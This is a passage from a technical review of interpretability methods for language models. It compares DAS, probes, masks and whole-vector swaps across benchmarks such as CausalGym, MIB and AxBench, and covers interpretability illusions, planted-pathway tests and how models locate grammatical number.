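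The gaps are much smaller than on CausalGym's polarity tasks, and some are too small to mean much. On indirect objects, the score is the squared error between the effect the causal model predicts and the effect the swap produces, so lower is better. For the position of the subject, DAS has an error of 2.20, the mask on neurons 2.22 and whole attention heads 2.45. For the subject's identity, DAS leads more clearly, at 2.08 against 2.35.

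No method did well on addition. Scores were at chance for Gemma-2-2B, which splits numbers into single digits, and Llama showed only faint signs of a carry variable. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have one, or may encode it in a way linear methods can't find. If there is no such variable, we can't use the ranking on this task to judge which method is best at finding it.

The ranking also depends on whether scores are averaged across layers or taken from each method's best layer. For the answer letter on the multiple-choice task in Gemma, DAS averages 95% across layers and the whole vector 61%, but in their best layers DAS gets 97% and the whole vector 100%. The perfect score is trivial, because copying the last token's state after the last layer copies the source's answer. A table of only best-layer scores would therefore rank the whole vector first, even though it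 is the least informative method.

### Attributes of cities

The task on cities originally comes from *RAVEL* (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models, 2024), which tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. Suppose the base prompt is "Paris is on the continent of" and the source prompt mentions Tokyo. Swapping in Tokyo's continent should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia", but swapping in its country or language should leave the answer as "Europe".

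This is a harder test of precision than CausalGym's grammatical pairs, in which base and source differ in only one variable, so a method isn't penalized for copying too much. In MIB's version of the task, the source doesn't need to resemble the base. Half of the sources concern a different attribute, and the other half are Wikipedia sentences that mention a city.

The original experiments tested five families of methods in Llama2-7B. DAS scored best when trained with a multi-task objective, which teaches it to change the target attribute and leave the others unchanged. The same objective also improved masks, so scores on this benchmark depend on how a method is trained as well as on the kind of direction or mask it uses.

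In MIB's version, half of the base prompts ask about the target attribute, so a swap that does nothing would be right about half of the time. Swapping the whole vector in Llama does no better, at 47% to 53%. DAS scores 75% for the continent but only 58% for the country.

Two later methods did better still. They come from a shared task, an open competition on MIB's two tracks, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report. A single team entered the track on causal variables, with two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a nonlinear function during training, and the other also adds a small neural network. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, again averaged over layers:

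| Variable | DAS | With nonlinear function | With added network |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| City's country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| City's language | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Addition, carry | 54 | 53 | not tested |
| Multiple choice, position | 77 | not tested | 81 |
| Multiple choice, letter | 94 | not tested | 95 |

The improvement is large on the cities task, small on multiple choice and absent on addition. Mueller and colleagues had hoped a more complex feature space might reveal the carry variable, but this attempt did not reveal it.

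Arad and colleagues warn that nonlinear methods may be flexible enough to learn a variable that the model doesn't have, and they ask for more controls to check for this. The same worry led Arora and colleagues to add a control task for DAS, which is far less flexible because it learns only a single direction. Until someone runs such controls on the nonlinear methods, a nine-point gain could reflect either a better description of the model or just a more powerful method.

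### Detecting and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on two more practical tasks, using Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Concept detection means determining from the model's states whether a concept is present, and steering means making the model's output express a given concept. Neither task requires a matched source sentence.

The rankings for detection and steering differ from each other and from CausalGym's. Difference-in-means is among the best methods for detection. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt works best, followed by finetuning (further training of the model). Sparse autoencoders aren't competitive at either task.

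Difference-in-means can detect concepts well and still place third on grammar, because a direction that is good for detecting a concept can be mediocre for swapping along. Prompting's success at steering isn't evidence against DAS, because a prompt changes the input and doesn't show which part of a state encodes the concept.

The poor result for sparse autoencoders is disputed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims in its full title that they "can outperform simple baselines". It applies AxBench's ratings to steering in two layers of Gemma-2-9b-it, with labels from several Stack Exchange forums. This challenges AxBench's conclusion about steering but not MIB's finding, because MIB tests swapping one variable while preserving another, not steering towards a concept. Arora and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders on CausalGym's pairs, and neither result substitutes for that test of grammar.

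### Which differences in ranking are real

CausalGym and MIB disagree most strikingly about copying the whole vector. In CausalGym's larger models, this method has the highest selectivity and also beats the probe on the score. In MIB, it comes last in every row of the Llama table except one, where PCA does worse. The design of the pairs is enough to explain this, without supposing that models store grammar differently from facts. When a grammatical pair differs only in number, the extra information in the source's state does little harm, but when the source is about a different city, copying everything changes attributes that should have stayed the same.

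The number of dimensions differs just as much. CausalGym allows every method except vanilla interchange exactly one direction. MIB gives DAS 16 dimensions for the carry and the answer's position, an eighth of the residual stream's dimensions for cities, and half of them for the answer letter. The letter gets so many because it has many possible values and the vectors that represent tokens occupy a large space. DAS in MIB is therefore a much more powerful intervention than DAS in CausalGym. PCA also differs. In CausalGym it is the single direction of greatest variation, while in MIB it is a set of components that a trained mask selects. PCA scores a fifth as high as DAS on grammar but almost as high on some science questions, and the mask may explain more of this improvement than the change of task does.

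The scoring rule exaggerates some gaps between methods and hides others. Suppose a model rates "some" 20 times as likely as "any". A swap that scores 4 multiplies the odds of "any" by 55, which makes it the likelier word. A swap that scores 10 also makes "any" likelier, but by a much larger margin. CausalGym would count the second swap as two and a half times as good, while MIB would count both as successes. DAS's very large lead on polarity items might therefore shrink greatly or even disappear if we counted changed answers instead.

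Including tasks that a model often fails can affect how methods compare, at least for small models. Arad and colleagues explain that MIB concentrates on combinations of model and task with at least 75% accuracy, and Mueller and colleagues also discard individual examples that the model gets wrong. CausalGym's averages include all tasks and examples. With a 75% threshold, only seven of the 29 tasks would remain for pythia-14m. DAS's average would rise from 3.94 to 4.13 and the probe's from 1.16 to 1.95, so DAS would score about twice as high as the probe instead of more than three times as high. For pythia-6.9b, 25 tasks would remain. DAS would still have the higher score, and the probe would still have the higher selectivity (4.27 to 2.66).

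Different baselines further limit the comparison between MIB and CausalGym. MIB omits linear probes and difference-in-means, which both score higher than DAS on grammar in CausalGym once the control score is subtracted. MIB's main results also don't subtract a score for arbitrary answers. MIB does require methods to leave other variables alone, which penalises changing too much, but a flexible method could learn to meet this requirement without using the model's own mechanism. DAS's first place in MIB therefore doesn't contradict its loss of first place in CausalGym, because MIB's main results include neither those two methods nor that subtraction.

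Two results hold across these differences. Methods that learn from the effect of their own swaps change the output more successfully than methods that don't, on questions about cities and multiple-choice questions as well as on grammar. Directions learned for swapping also generally work better than single neurons, as the comparison between DAS and masks shows. The evidence for this second result comes only from MIB and the artificial tasks, because CausalGym doesn't include masks.

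Each of the four benchmarks has at least one author who helped develop DAS, so more independent confirmation would be useful. There is no sign that this has biased the results, and CausalGym's control task exposed a weakness of DAS. But choices such as the training objective, the number of dimensions and the amount of tuning can easily favour the method a group knows best. Mueller and colleagues say they didn't search exhaustively for the best settings for any of their baselines.

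### One protocol for both kinds of task

None of these benchmarks tests the same methods, with the same settings and scoring, on both grammatical and non-grammatical tasks. All of CausalGym's tasks test grammar. MIB has no tasks on agreement, polarity items or filler–gap dependencies. Its closest task to a grammatical one is indirect object identification, since the model has to track who did what, but the model chooses between two names that would both be grammatical.

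DAS and whole-vector swaps are the only methods that appear in CausalGym and MIB in recognisably the same form, and even DAS has a different number of dimensions in each. CausalGym also uses different models (Pythia) from MIB (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-2). If a method did better in one benchmark than in the other, it would be unclear whether the task, the model or the settings were responsible.

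It is therefore unclear whether the probe's advantage in selectivity is specific to grammar. Arora and colleagues call for tests of multi-dimensional and nonlinear methods, and for tests on a wider range of behaviour. The simplest way to connect the two kinds of benchmark might be to add probes and difference-in-means to MIB, along with a control task whose words fit neither answer better than the other. It would be just as feasible to bring MIB's kind of test to grammar, with "The author near the senators" as the base and "The authors near the senator" as the source. Both nouns differ in number between the two, and a swap would have to change one noun's number without changing the other's. Copying the whole vector would then have no special advantage, and the grammar test would require the same precision as the test on attributes of cities.

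## When a successful swap does not show the model's own mechanism

Suppose DAS finds a direction at the subject's position in "The key to the cabinet", and a swap along it changes the verb from "is" to "are". It is natural to conclude that the model uses this direction to carry the subject's number. The conclusion rests on three assumptions:

1. A direction can have this effect only if the network has learned something about number.
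2. The swap changes the verb by the same route that the model uses on ordinary sentences.
3. The method is limited enough that it would have failed if the model worked some other way.

There is evidence against each of them.

### Steering a network that has learned nothing

*Interpretability at Scale*, the 2023 study of Alpaca, found that a trained intervention could steer a randomly initialised model. Such a model has learned no grammar, so no direction in it can be its mechanism for agreement. Arora and colleagues use control tasks to address this flexibility of trained interventions.

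This is possible because even random states differ from word to word. The template from Yao and colleagues has 16 subject nouns, so in a random network as wide as pythia-1b, the subject's position has only 32 possible states at any layer (16 singular and 16 plural), each with 2,048 entries. Thirty-two random vectors in a space that large are almost certainly linearly independent. If they are, there is a direction along which every plural has coordinate 1 and every singular has coordinate 0. There is also such a direction for any other division of the 32 words, even a random one. DAS then only has to tilt the direction towards one that happens to raise the probability of "are".

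Testing a noun from outside the list would reveal the problem, because its random state would fall on the correct side only by chance. CausalGym's test sentences could easily fail to reveal it, because they reuse the training vocabulary.

### Waking a silent pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, challenge the second assumption. They start with a tiny network that takes a number x and has three hidden units:

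hidden state = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

The output is always x, and the third unit carries it. The first unit also holds x but is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The second unit is dormant. It is 0 for every input, but any other value would change the output.

We now swap along (0.71, 0.71, 0), the direction halfway between the first two units, with 1 as the base and 5 as the source.

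1. The base's state is (1, 0, 1), with coordinate 0.71 along the direction.
2. The source's state is (5, 0, 5), with coordinate 3.54.
3. The swap adds the difference, 2.83, times the direction, which is (2, 2, 0). The new state is (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, exactly what the source would give.

The swap succeeds perfectly, even though the third unit still holds 1. The first unit differs between the inputs, and the second affects the output. Swapping either alone does nothing. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

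They then looked for such a case in GPT-2 small, using indirect object identification, the task about Mary and John. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. An MLP in this model has 3,072 hidden units but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state are disconnected from its output.

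| What they swapped | Fall in the preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name. Copying the whole MLP state slightly strengthened the right answer, so the learned direction had an effect that the MLP doesn't normally have. In the residual stream, the learned direction kept most of its effect (127.5%) after its disconnected part was removed. Makelov and colleagues argue that swaps there are less prone to the illusion. This is reassuring for CausalGym, whose swaps are all in the residual stream.

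### The reply

Several of the researchers who developed DAS and CausalGym disagreed. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) applies the same test, removing the disconnected part, to the tiny network's third unit, which is supposed to be the right answer. The part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along that part moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5, so the third unit fails the test too.

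This calculation contains a small mistake, because the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length 0.45 and the swap formula needs a direction of length 1. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss of effect larger, but it removes the loss, and the output becomes 5. Their conclusion still holds, because the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network with or without rescaling. With rescaling, the illusory direction also gives 5. Without it, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the good direction keeps 20%. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction is artificial here, because one can rotate the hidden units so that the illusory direction takes over the third unit's role. They think it is meaningful in a real transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix different components.

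Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed only about 4% of the answers, which they regard as a null result. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection and argue that a component responsible for half of the shift matters even if it can't change the answer alone, since several components usually contribute. Both points seem fair. A further experiment, on factual recall, is harder to defend because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction could have learned only to produce one answer.

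Part of the disagreement is about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues argue that these directions reflect real facts about how a network responds to interventions. That is true, but a network's response to an unusual state may not show how it handles "The keys to the cabinet". The two sides can't have been very far apart, since Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also an author of the 2024 published version of the paper it responds to.

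### How one direction can outdo the whole state

On CausalGym's polarity tasks, DAS has a larger effect than copying the whole vector, even though the whole vector includes everything along DAS's direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that if a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole. Swapping one part can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole only if swapping the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction.

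Their example needs two dimensions. Suppose that going from the base to the source changes the state by (1, 0), and that the output rises by the sum of the changes in the state's two entries.

| Swap | Change in the state | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Along (0.92, 0.38) | (0.85, 0.35) | 1.21 |
| Along (−0.38, 0.92) | (0.15, −0.35) | −0.21 |

The extra effect comes from the second entry, which is the same in both sentences. If the output depended on the second entry alone, copying the whole state would have no effect, but a swap along (0.71, 0.71) would still have an effect of 0.5 through the silent pathway described earlier.

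Swapping the state along a single direction can have a larger effect than swapping the whole state. How much larger depends on the angle θ between the average change in the state and the direction that the output responds to. If the output responds to the same direction in all pairs, the largest possible effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times that of swapping the whole state, which is 1.21 times at 45 degrees and 3.4 times at 80 degrees.

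DAS's usual loss keeps falling as the probability of the source's word rises, so training favours such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the loss, training DAS to match the effect the network itself produces instead of maximizing the effect, and most of the excess disappeared. They conclude that DAS outscores whole-vector copying on CausalGym because of this excess, not because it has found better regions. Its huge scores on polarity items are therefore not evidence that it isolates polarity more cleanly.

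### Maps that can fit any algorithm

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any reversible function can replace the rotation that DAS learns, then under fairly weak conditions some such function aligns any network with any algorithm. The conditions include that different inputs produce different states and that the network can produce every output from some state.

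Roughly speaking, a function with no limit on its complexity can act as a lookup table. If every sentence has its own state, the function can give each state whatever "number" coordinate the algorithm requires, then map the swapped coordinates back to a state that produces the required verb. The swap then succeeds because the grammar is in the function rather than in the network.

The experiments agree with the theorem. In randomly initialised networks, non-linear maps gave the predicted output for over 80% of swaps on hierarchical equality and up to 100% on indirect object identification. They also worked on the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the latter task at all. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the map may be more informative about the model than the score is.

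As Sutter and colleagues note, the theorem doesn't apply to linear maps. A rotation has far less freedom than an arbitrary function, so a linear method can fail, and its success is some evidence about the model's mechanism. Linear methods can still mislead, though. The example of 32 nouns in a random network shows that a single direction can fit a small dataset, and Tanyel and Ayvaz quote Sutter and colleagues as saying that linear maps sometimes score higher than the network's accuracy on the task.

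DAS might also miss a variable stored non-linearly, because it searches only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear encoding is already strong. For binary grammatical variables, the linear restriction still seems reasonable, because it makes it possible for the test to fail.

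### A benchmark with planted pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful swaps used the model's own mechanism, so a detector can't be tested against known answers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) create known answers by adding pathways to four trained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Each planted unit sits two or four layers after the swap, at the last token, and computes

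activity = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to the MLP there and u is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark sentence. The unit is therefore inactive on all of them, and the model's answers don't change. If a swap pushes x past the threshold, the unit switches on and can change the preferred answer.

There are 24 units in each configuration. Half respond to directions in which natural states vary a lot, so a swap can reach them by going too far in a normal direction. The other half respond to directions in which natural states hardly vary. The pathways come in four versions:

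- **Silent:** new units push the answers directly.
- **Hijacked:** the units drive one existing neuron.
- **Distributed:** the units drive 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** the units drive 128 existing neurons, but each neuron stays within its natural range, so only the combination is unusual.

One task tests subject–verb agreement with openings like "The keys near the cabinet", using 47 noun pairs and both singular and plural attractors. The other tests pronoun gender with openings like "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions in total.

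They call a swap a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the source's answer only when the planted pathways are on. Suppose a swap puts "are" 3 logits ahead of "is". If "are" would be 1 logit behind with the pathways off, the swap is a wrong-mechanism success. A looser label, pathway-dominated, applies when the pathways supply more than half of the lead. If turning them off cuts the lead from 3 logits to 1, the swap is pathway-dominated, even though "are" still wins.

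The table gives the percentage of DAS's successes that were pathway-dominated, as a range over the silent, hijacked and distributed versions. "With" means DAS learned its direction with the pathways in place. "Without" means DAS learned it on the original model, before Liu and Chen added the pathways.

| Model | Agreement, with | Agreement, without | Gender, with | Gender, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
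| GPT-2 small | 0–7 | 2–3 | 90–95 | 56–77 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 17–26 | 2–3 | 81–91 | 39–53 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 46–47 | 13–24 | 86–97 | 47–63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47–76 | 4–13 | 95–100 | 31–60 |

On gender, DAS nearly always took the planted route when it was available during training. It did so less often on agreement, which Liu and Chen link to agreement's strong natural signal, but the share was much higher in the two largest models. The "without" figures probably overstate the risk from an ordinary swap. Liu and Chen multiplied those swaps by a random factor between 0.2 and 4, so many must have overshot. DAS took in-range pathways less often, with shares of 7–38% on agreement and 6–25% on gender.

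Even when DAS was trained so that it could not use the genuine direction or the 32 main directions of variation, it still succeeded on 12–26% of gender examples in GPT-2 with the first three versions. All of those successes were pathway-dominated.

### Which detectors work

One way to catch a wrong-mechanism success is to measure how far the swapped state is from any natural state. Liu and Chen compare this with two detectors that use activity in later layers. One measures how unusual that activity is. The other, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, reruns the model while keeping every later MLP neuron at the last token within the range it shows on ordinary sentences with the same answer. It then measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. A variant first moves the later activity towards its nearest natural examples, which should help with unusual combinations.

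Each score is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. "Visible" includes the silent, hijacked and distributed versions, and the ranges span all four models.

| Detector | Agreement, visible | Agreement, in-range | Gender, visible | Gender, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from nearest natural state | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 | 0.21–0.44 | 0.25–0.46 |
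| Unusual later activity | 0.76–0.94 | 0.56–0.91 | 0.57–0.90 | 0.35–0.48 |
| Hidden-Pathway Contribution | 0.88–1.00 | 0.63–0.94 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.39–0.70 |
| The same, with the variant step | 0.87–0.99 | 0.75–0.90 | 0.82–0.93 | 0.48–0.85 |

A swapped state's distance from natural states is often a misleading guide to whether the swap worked through the model's own mechanism. On gender, swaps that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small shift can be enough to trigger a planted pathway, while a genuine change of answer often needs a larger one.

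Keeping neurons in their natural range works well when the pathway pushes them outside it. This is partly by construction, because the procedure switches off the planted units in the silent version. Pathways that stay within the natural range are a more informative test, and no detector is reliable on them for gender in Qwen.

A penalty during training can also prevent some of the problem. When Liu and Chen applied DAS to gender in GPT-2, they penalised it for producing unnatural activity in later layers. The share of its successes that were pathway-dominated fell from nearly 100% to under 5% for the visible versions, though the success rate also fell somewhat.

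Planted pathways show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. In the unmodified models, Liu and Chen counted successes in which out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical natural preference. For whole-vector swaps, difference-in-means and DAS, these made up at most 0.8% of successes on any task, and 0.0% on agreement in all four models. This is reassuring for agreement studies. However, the same count detected 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways but at most 2.6% through in-range ones, so it can't rule out in-range pathways, which are the hardest to detect.

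Qwen was the exception. When DAS couldn't use its original direction or the main direction of variation, it succeeded on only 6% of agreement examples, but 49 of those 154 successes depended on out-of-range activity. Liu and Chen call these 49 cases candidates because confirming the diagnosis would require a planted pathway.

### Checks to run

| Check | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
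|---|---|---|
| The method fails on an untrained model | The method creates the effect by itself | A silent pathway that arises in training |
| The direction does no more than vanilla interchange at the same site | An effect inflated by the training objective | A silent pathway as strong as the real one |
| The swap works on unseen words | A direction fitted to a list of words | A silent pathway that any plural noun can trigger |
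| The swap works in new templates | A direction tied to one sentence structure | Whether the model normally uses the direction |
| Ablating the rest of the space leaves the verb choice intact | Number depends on something outside the direction | Whether the direction combines unrelated parts |
| Other variables stay the same | The swap copies or damages too much | A silent pathway that affects only the verb |

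The first check requires training a new direction on the untrained model, because the direction learned on the trained model would have no meaning there. Pythia is convenient for this because its public checkpoints include one from before training.

Vanilla interchange needs some care as a reference, since a single position may hold only part of the information about number. The effect of changing the whole input is not an upper limit either. On a sentiment task in Pythia-410m, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that copying the states at just the adjective and the verb had about 120% of that effect in two layers.

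Testing on new templates gives clearer evidence when the swap works than when it fails. The swap can fail even if the direction is genuine, because an adverb before the verb may lead the model to store number at a position the researcher did not test.

Strictly, ablating the rest of the space means replacing every coordinate except the one along the direction with its average. In a large model, that destroys most of what the model needs to produce any verb. A milder version copies everything except the direction from the source, which should leave the verb unchanged. If the verb changes, number is also encoded elsewhere. If the base's verb becomes even more likely, the rest of the space counteracts the direction's effect, which is the sign of an inflated direction. But the illusory direction in the three-unit network passes this milder test. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, copying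 everything else gives the state (3, −2, 5), and the output is still 1.

Searching the rest of the space for other directions that work is equally ambiguous. In unmodified Pythia-6.9B, DAS succeeded on 33% of agreement examples when only the original direction and one main direction of variation were excluded, and none of these successes relied on out-of-range neurons. The most likely explanation is that the model encodes number along more than one direction.

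The natural way to check for side effects is to monitor the number of the second noun. A planted unit that only makes "are" more likely would pass this check, since it doesn't change the second noun's number. Detecting it requires examining the later layers, and Hidden-Pathway Contribution covers only part of them. It restricts MLP neurons at the last token, whereas Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS's excess inside the network runs mostly through attention.

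## Locating number and gender: agreement, reflexives and pronouns

To find where a model holds the subject's number, researchers run the same swap at every layer and every region of a template, then arrange the scores in a grid. The grid is a map of the route from subject to verb. Suppose a 16-layer model handles "The key to the cabinet" in the simplest possible way, with one attention head in layer 9 that copies the number from "key" to "cabinet". The map would look like this:

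| Swap made after layer | key | to | the | cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | verb changes | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| 9 to 16 | no effect | no effect | no effect | verb changes |

The state at "key" still encodes number after layer 9, and a probe there would detect it. But swapping that state doesn't change the model's output, because no later layer uses it. A site's score therefore shows whether the rest of the network still uses the information encoded there.

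Real maps are messier. If two heads each copied part of the signal, one in layer 6 and one in layer 12, swaps at "key" and at "cabinet" would both have a partial effect in the layers between. Number could also travel through an intermediate word, which would produce an effect in a third column. Arora and colleagues found such a relay in pythia-1b on a polarity task, with sentence openings like "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed". The effect of "No" moves to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones.

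A map shows where the model uses a difference in number or gender, but not what rule it follows. In every agreement and reflexive template in CausalGym, the subject is also the first noun in the sentence. A model that matched the verb or reflexive to the first noun would therefore produce the same map as one that matched it to the subject.

### From LSTM units to linear encodings

The earliest interventions on agreement were on LSTMs. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) trained probes to read number from an LSTM's states as it processed a sentence. When the LSTM later predicted the wrong verb, the probes could show where the number information had gone wrong. Using the probes to correct the states during difficult sentences raised the LSTM's accuracy a lot, which showed that the information affected the output. But a correction only pushes towards the right verb, so it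 is a weaker test than a swap, which has to produce the other verb.

In *The Emergence of Number and Syntax Units in LSTM Language Models*, Lakretz and colleagues (2019) found that two individual units carried most of the information about number over long distances. Other units, which tracked sentence structure, partly controlled those two.

Transformers don't have a single running state, so the question became which positions and layers hold the subject's number. Finlayson and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, measured how much of the effect of changing that number passes through each neuron in several sentence structures. The models relied on similar sets of neurons for similar structures, but overall they seemed to have two distinct mechanisms and to use one or the other depending on the structure.

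Two studies of BERT then looked for directions that encode number, instead of neurons. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri and colleagues (2022) removed number from BERT's states and checked whether agreement got worse. They concluded that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number, with separate encodings for nouns and verbs. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) changed BERT's verb forms in predictable ways by changing the linear encoding of the subject's number. They found this encoding at the subject in the first layer and at the verb in the last. In the middle layers it was spread over several positions, particularly when the sentence had more than one cue to the subject's number.

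BERT reads the whole sentence at once with the verb masked, so the verb has its own position. A left-to-right model like Pythia predicts the verb from the position of the word before it, so the subject's number has to reach that word. Apart from this difference, later work on left-to-right models is also consistent with a linear encoding of number that starts at the subject and ends where the model predicts the verb.

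Estimates of how many model components handle agreement have changed. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, Marks and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find agreement circuits with fewer than 250 nodes in pythia-70m and gemma-2-2b, and Arora and colleagues (2026) then showed that circuits made of ordinary MLP activations can be just as sparse. This weakens the case for autoencoders, at least for agreement, since part of their appeal was that they would give simpler circuits than neurons do. Yao and colleagues' own circuit in pythia-1b has only 18 neurons and one attention head. These counts are comparable only when the circuits are required to explain the same share of the effect.

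### One axis near the end of the network

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) studies agreement in six models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (32 billion). All the interventions are on the last token before the verb, so they don't test other token positions. Intervening in the early layers has little effect, as expected if information about the subject's number hasn't reached that token yet. In the late layers of each model, a single direction controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

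The method is called Algorithmic Core Extraction. It first scores each prompt by adding the model's logits for "are" and "were" and subtracting those for "is" and "was". It then looks for a direction that meets two conditions. The states must differ along it from prompt to prompt, and a small movement along it must change the score. If the score responds to movement in the same way on every prompt, the direction is proportional to

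C g

where C is the covariance matrix of the states and g is the gradient of the score. Suppose the state has two independent entries with variances of 4 and 0.25, and the score responds equally to both, so g = (1, 1). The direction is then proportional to (4, 0.25), which is almost entirely the first entry. LDA has the opposite preference and favours entries that vary little.

The axis is close to the difference-in-means direction, with an average cosine of 0.92. The method uses gradients of the verb score, so it takes the model's output into account, which a probe does not. But unlike DAS, it doesn't use intervention results to choose the direction, so it has less opportunity to learn how to force an answer.

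The 1,200 prompts come from five templates, which include prepositional phrases, relative clauses ("The key that guards the cabinets"), openings that put another noun first ("In this ancient kingdom, the key to the cabinets") and a deliberately ungrammatical type ("There key near the boxes"). Schiffman either keeps only the axis and sets everything else to its average, removes the axis, or flips the state along it. The last two interventions are erasure and reflection, but measured from the average state instead of zero.

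The results below are AUC values. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen plural prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen singular one. A value of 1 means every plural prompt scores higher than every singular prompt, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every plural prompt scores lower.

| Model | Layer of the axis | Unchanged | Only axis kept | Axis removed | Axis flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
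| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 12 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 22 of 24 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28 of 32 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 of 42 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62 of 64 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

After the flip in GPT-2 Small, the singular prompt gets the higher score in 96% of comparisons. This figure is an AUC, which compares prompts with each other and is unaffected by any general preference for one verb form, so it isn't the share of verbs that changed. Schiffman gives probabilities for one prompt, "The key next to the cabinets", where the flip lowers the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raises that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75, a log odds-ratio of about 6.5.

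Removing the axis lowers the AUC to between 0.10 and 0.24, so the model now tends to favor the wrong verb. This is surprising because the AUC should fall only to 0.5 if the axis held all the model's information about number. A possible reason is that the second noun in the prompts always has the opposite number to the subject, so a model that can no longer use "key" and follows "cabinets" instead will score below chance. This would also explain why keeping only the axis gives a higher AUC than leaving the model unchanged, since it removes the influence of "cabinets".

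As in the original SyntaxGym items, the second noun here always has the opposite number to the subject, so either noun's number predicts the verb equally well. Schiffman therefore also tested prompts in which the two numbers vary independently. Keeping only the extracted axis still preserved agreement, and removing it still damaged it. The first principal component and the model's output weights for the verbs each failed at least one of these two tests.

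The location of the axis is a bigger limitation. It is in the final layer in two of the models and within the last few layers in the others, and Schiffman chose the layer where flipping had the largest effect. By that point the choice of verb is more or less fixed, so a flip shows how the model represents that choice, but little about how it stored the number of "key" or carried it forward. The late location also helps explain how the model can do the task with only one coordinate intact. In an earlier layer, setting everything else to its average would destroy information that later layers need. The score also compares only four verbs, so it wouldn't show that other predictions had become useless.

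Generated text provides better evidence that the axis represents number and not just the choice between "is" and "are". Whenever a form of "be" is likely as the next word, the procedure moves the state along the axis just far enough to reverse the model's preference. With this change, GPT-2 Medium continued the opening of the Declaration of Independence with "that all men is created equal". Llama wrote "artificial intelligence have already made great strides", although neither "has" nor "have" was among the verbs that defined the axis. However, the procedure acts only where a form of "be" is likely, so it mostly tests verbs that could appear in the same place.

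Because the models have different state spaces, Schiffman compares the six axes indirectly, by correlating the coordinates that the same prompts get in different models. The correlations are 0.92 to 0.97 among the three GPT-2 models and 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. Some correlation is guaranteed, because every axis separates singular from plural. But the correlations stay positive after controlling for the grammatical number of both nouns, so the models also tend to agree on which prompts are clearly plural and which are borderline.

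### Sentence structure or word order

Neither a map nor an axis shows whether a model finds the subject by its place in the structure or by counting nouns. To test this, one can change the structure the model represents and check whether its output changes to match. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) do this in GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*.

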